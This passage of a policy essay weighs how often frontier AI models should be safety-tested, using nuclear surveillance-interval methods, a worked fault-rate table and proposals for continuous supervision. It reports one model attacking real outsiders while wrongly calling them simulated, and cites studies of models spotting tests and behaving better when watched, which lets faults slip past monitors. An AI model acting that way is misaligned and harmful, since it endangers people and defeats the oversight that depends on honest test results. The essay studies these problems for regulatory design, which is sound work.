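Safeguards can also share a cause of failure. During a security exercise in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model tried to attack real people outside the exercise while stating, wrongly, that they were simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated the incident for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They point out that in a similar incident at Anthropic, the company's after-the-fact monitor would probably have missed the behavior, because the model's faulty reasoning would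 have made its actions look justified. The same error could get past both the model's own restraint and the monitor, which a nuclear analyst would model as a common-cause failure.

Developers would most likely cite monitoring to support less frequent testing, but this safeguard may be getting weaker. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are declining, some faster than the institute expected. A developer should therefore support any claim about monitoring with recent results on the model in question, rather than rely on good results from earlier models.

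### A body that can refuse

Currently, no regulator has to approve a longer interval between AI tests before it takes effect. The UK AI Security Institute gets access to some models before release but does not approve or ban them, as Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* explains. Private assessors are often even less independent. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope and could sometimes block publication of bad results.

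Under a rule modeled on the surveillance frequency control program, a public body would approve a developer's method once instead of ruling on every interval. It would inspect how the developer applies the method and have the power to restore the old interval. Regulators could adopt such a rule before anyone agrees on a numerical risk limit, but the method they approved would then lack a major part, the limit for deciding whether a change adds too much risk.

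### An invented example

The reliability formula for imperfect tests shows which missing numbers matter most. Suppose dangerous faults arise in a model at a rate of 1 percent a month, a figure invented here because nobody has measured the rate. A fault is any weakness or ability that makes the model dangerous without the developer knowing, such as a new way around its safeguards.

If every test finds every fault and the developer fixes each at once, the average chance that the model has an undetected fault is 1.5 percent with tests every three months and 3 percent with tests every six. If the tests find only half of the faults, and the rest remain until a much deeper review every 24 months, the missed faults contribute 6 percentage points to the average chance, whatever the test interval.

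| Share of faults that tests can find | Undetected, tests every three months | Undetected, tests every six months | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.5% | 3% | 2 times |
| 90% | 2.55% | 3.9% | 1.5 times |
| 50% | 6.75% | 7.5% | 1.1 times |

As with the standby pump, the increase looks smallest where the tests are worst, so a regulator needs to see the totals as well.

The table also supports the reason Anthropic gave for moving from three months to six, which was to make time for better tests. A developer that used the extra time to raise coverage from 50 to 90 percent would cut the undetected share from 6.75 to 3.9 percent. Raising coverage to a little over 58 percent would be enough to offset the longer interval. The argument is weaker for a developer whose tests are already good. Above about 86 percent coverage, even perfect tests every six months would leave more faults undetected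 than the existing tests do every three. Because the result depends on coverage before and after the change, a developer that makes this argument should publish an estimate of both.

Nobody knows the real coverage of AI tests, but Ziosi and colleagues give several reasons why it could be low. Testers may allow a model fewer attempts, less computing time or weaker tools than its users will later have, and small differences in a task's wording can change the result.

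#### If the fault rate rises

A pump's failure rate usually stays fairly steady for years, but an AI model's could climb quickly as the developer adds abilities and attackers gain practice. Every figure in the table grows in proportion to this rate. If it doubles to 2 percent a month, perfect tests every three months leave a 3 percent chance of an undetected fault, the same as six-month tests did at the old rate. The model is then twice as likely to have an undetected fault as before, even though the developer has kept to its schedule.

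More frequent testing can make up for this only if the tests catch enough of the faults. With 90 percent coverage, the developer could get back to 3.9 percent by testing about every seven weeks instead of every six months. With 50 percent coverage, even daily testing would not bring it back to 7.5 percent, because the faults the tests miss would contribute 12 percentage points on their own.

Past records also understate a rising rate. If the rate doubles every year, its average over the last 12 months is about 40 percent lower than its average over the next six. NEI's check with a tripled failure rate would cover that difference at first. But a rate that doubles every year triples in about 19 months, so the tripled rate would soon be the expected rate instead of a cautious assumption.

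### When a model recognizes the test

Coverage may also fall as models improve. Unlike a pump, an AI model can sometimes distinguish a test from an emergency, and it may behave better when it classifies a situation as a test.

Models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 records of conversations and computer tasks, some from tests and some from real use, and asked 12 models to identify the tests. Given one record of each kind, a model would rate the test as more test-like 76 to 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older ones. Because the models were asked directly, the study did not measure how often they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer.

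Other work suggests that models do sometimes act differently when they think they are being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation led to more covert behavior, while adding thoughts about being tested led to less. Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, the results are better evidence of causation than a correlation would be.

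Results from robotics are mixed. In *SayDo* (2026), a set of safety tests with simulated robots, the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the hazardous episodes in which its reasoning showed that it suspected a test, and in 39 percent of the others. Yet suspicion did not systematically change outcomes. In one episode, the model recognized the test, concluded that the test probably required pouring a dangerous liquid, and poured it.

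A drop from 39 to 24 percent would make a fault look rarer than it is but would not hide it, since a tester who ran the scenario 20 times would almost certainly see the behavior at least once. Behavior that disappears completely whenever a model identifies a scenario as a likely test is more worrying, because repeating the test would never reveal it.

The UK investigation shows how this complicates a safety record. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated security exercises and recorded how often each attacked outsiders. Anthropic's later models attacked outsiders far less often than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that the exercise was a test of their conduct. The investigators therefore could not be confident that the improvement came from better alignment, meaning models more reliably doing what their developers intend.

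Tests can also overstate risk. Anthropic tested two newer models in a simulation of a Mythos 5 incident, and they took harmful actions only after stating that the setting was simulated. Such models might behave better in the real world than in the test. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating bad behavior in a simulation as important evidence, partly because Mythos 5 also called real people simulated.

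Anthropic accepts in its 2026 risk report that models may notice tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. If growing awareness lowered coverage in the invented example from 90 to 50 percent, with tests every six months, the undetected share would rise from 3.9 to 7.5 percent and the tests would find 44 percent fewer faults. The developer's record would look better even though its model had become more dangerous, and the developer could cite that record when requesting a longer interval. A regulator should therefore give little weight to a run of clean tests unless the developer can show that its tests still work.

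### How far the nuclear comparison goes

There is a wider dispute over whether AI governance should borrow from the nuclear field at all. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. Most of the review covers the early atomic age, arms races and international treaties. One group of works deals with domestic safety rules and calls for developers to prevent harm and set acceptable levels of risk in advance. Several of these works treat agencies such as the NRC and the FAA as possible models. Hatz describes this group as quite optimistic that AI regulation can build on proven frameworks.

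Critics reply that the two technologies are too different to compare. Software is harder to track than uranium, AI develops much faster, private companies lead the work, and experts disagree about the danger. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that a comparison can be useful without a close match. It can supply concepts, show which approaches fail, and make ambitious policies easier to discuss.

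The review's argument applies reasonably well to test intervals, although they are not its subject. Test coverage and common-cause failure are useful concepts for AI even though nobody can yet quantify them reliably. Davis-Besse is a warning, because the NRC's estimate there left out the kind of damage that was occurring. The review's optimism about proven frameworks is harder to extend to AI intervals, because the nuclear method for setting intervals depends heavily on failure data from similar equipment. An AI regulator that copied the calculations would have to use guesses in place of that data.

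*A proposal for an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) could help with this problem. It draws on reporting rules in nuclear power, aviation and biological research. Before releasing a model to the public, a developer would write a structured argument that the model does not threaten national security. The developer would then have to tell a government agency within 24 hours of discovering any event that weakens a claim in that argument.

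Ortega does not discuss test intervals, but a developer could include in its case the claim that a model is unlikely to become dangerous within six months. If users found a way in week ten to double the model's score on a hacking test, that claim would be weaker, and the developer might have to return to three-month tests until someone reviewed the case. This approach would restore the shorter interval earlier than NEI's rule, which does so after the longer interval has contributed to a failure. Acting on early signs makes more sense when a single failure could be severe.

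### Continuous supervision instead of fixed intervals

Another proposal does concern intervals directly. Regulators would watch the leading AI developers continuously, much as US regulators watch the largest banks. Supervisors would have broad rights to demand documents, logs and test results. They would receive some information daily and some quarterly, and a permanent team would follow each company. In 2014, the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the eight largest bank groups.

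The main argument is that an examination every six months may come too late if a company's safety can deteriorate within weeks. Tests timed to a public release also miss dangers that arise while staff use a model internally. Supporters add that companies find it harder to prepare for questions they can't predict, and that the expense is manageable because only a few companies build the most capable models.

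The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reaches a similar position based on evidence of test recognition. Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29 percent of transcripts from the company's main behavioral tests. The institute concludes that control should depend less on pre-release tests and more on gradual release, live data, incident handling and repeated authorization.

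Supervisors who work closely with one company for years may come to share its outlook. Bank regulators limit this risk by rotating supervisors between institutions and making them wait before taking a job with a company they supervised. Much of what supervisors decide would also stay confidential, and they would depend on the company to select and explain most of what they see. If AI systems are becoming harder to monitor, supervisors will not necessarily learn more from having more monitoring data.

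Supervision would not remove the need to choose intervals either. Bank supervisors combine constant light checks with occasional deep examinations, and someone has to decide how often to do the deep ones. US reactors have both resident inspectors and fixed test intervals.

The strongest case for supervision may be that it finds faults routine tests miss, more than that it adds more frequent checks. In the invented example, suppose tests every six months find half of the faults, and supervisors' deeper reviews find the rest within 12 months instead of 24. The undetected share then falls from 7.5 to 4.5 percent. Going back to three-month tests without those reviews would lower it only to 6.75 percent.

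### What a request could contain now

An AI developer that wanted to extend an interval from three months to six could already write a request in the format used for nuclear requests. The table lists what each part could include and how much of it would be based on evidence.

| Part of the request | What the developer could supply | What it would rest on |
|---|---|---|
| The change | The model version, its tools and safeguards, and both intervals | Records |
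| The reason | Time and staff needed for past tests, and the better tests that extra time would allow | Records for the past; a promise for the better tests |
| Accidents | Scenarios traced from the model's abilities to specific harms | Documented analysis; *argument alone* that the list is complete enough |
| Fault rate | Faults found so far, by tests and by users, with the rate tripled as a check | Thin data for the past; *argument alone* for the next six months |
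| Test coverage | The share of deliberately planted faults that a separate team finds | Evidence for planted faults; *argument alone* that real ones are as easy to find |
| Increase in accident risk | A pessimistic upper figure from expert judgment | *Argument alone* |
| Acceptable increase | A limit that the developer proposes and defends | *Argument alone* |
| Safeguards between tests | Recent results from staged attacks on the filters and monitors | Evidence for known attacks; *argument alone* that the safeguards fail independently |
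| Early tests | Events that trigger a test before six months, such as major retraining or a score near a threshold | A commitment that an outsider can check |
| Decision | The names of those who approved the change, and the view of a reviewer who could refuse it | Records, if the company gives someone that power |

The NRC also accepts argument alone for some changes, but mostly where the equipment does little to prevent an accident. For AI, the arguments would cover the size of the risk and the limit on it, which are central to the case. A regulator would have good reason to refuse the requested six-month interval for a model near a dangerous threshold. If the model were far below every threshold and had strict triggers for early tests, the regulator could reasonably allow a four-month interval first and ask for results.

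The coverage row deserves the most effort, because the developer can improve it without waiting for an accident or an agreed risk limit. One team could train copies of the model with hidden faults, including some that appear only when the model detects no signs of a test. A second team, which doesn't know what the faults are, would then run the normal tests. If it found 12 of 20 faults, the estimated coverage would be 60 percent, though with so few faults the true figure could be anywhere from about 40 to 80 percent.

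AI developers can also collect evidence that reactor operators cannot, by saving a copy of the model every month and testing it later. A reactor operator cannot go back and test a pump as it was in March. When a six-month test finds a dangerous ability, staff can run the same test on the saved copies to see when the ability first appeared. This would show how long it had gone unnoticed and whether a three-month test would have caught it. The copies would not recreate the users and outside tools of the time, and the test would still miss any faults it cannot detect. After several rounds, though, the developer could use the dates when abilities first appeared in place of part of its argument about the fault rate.
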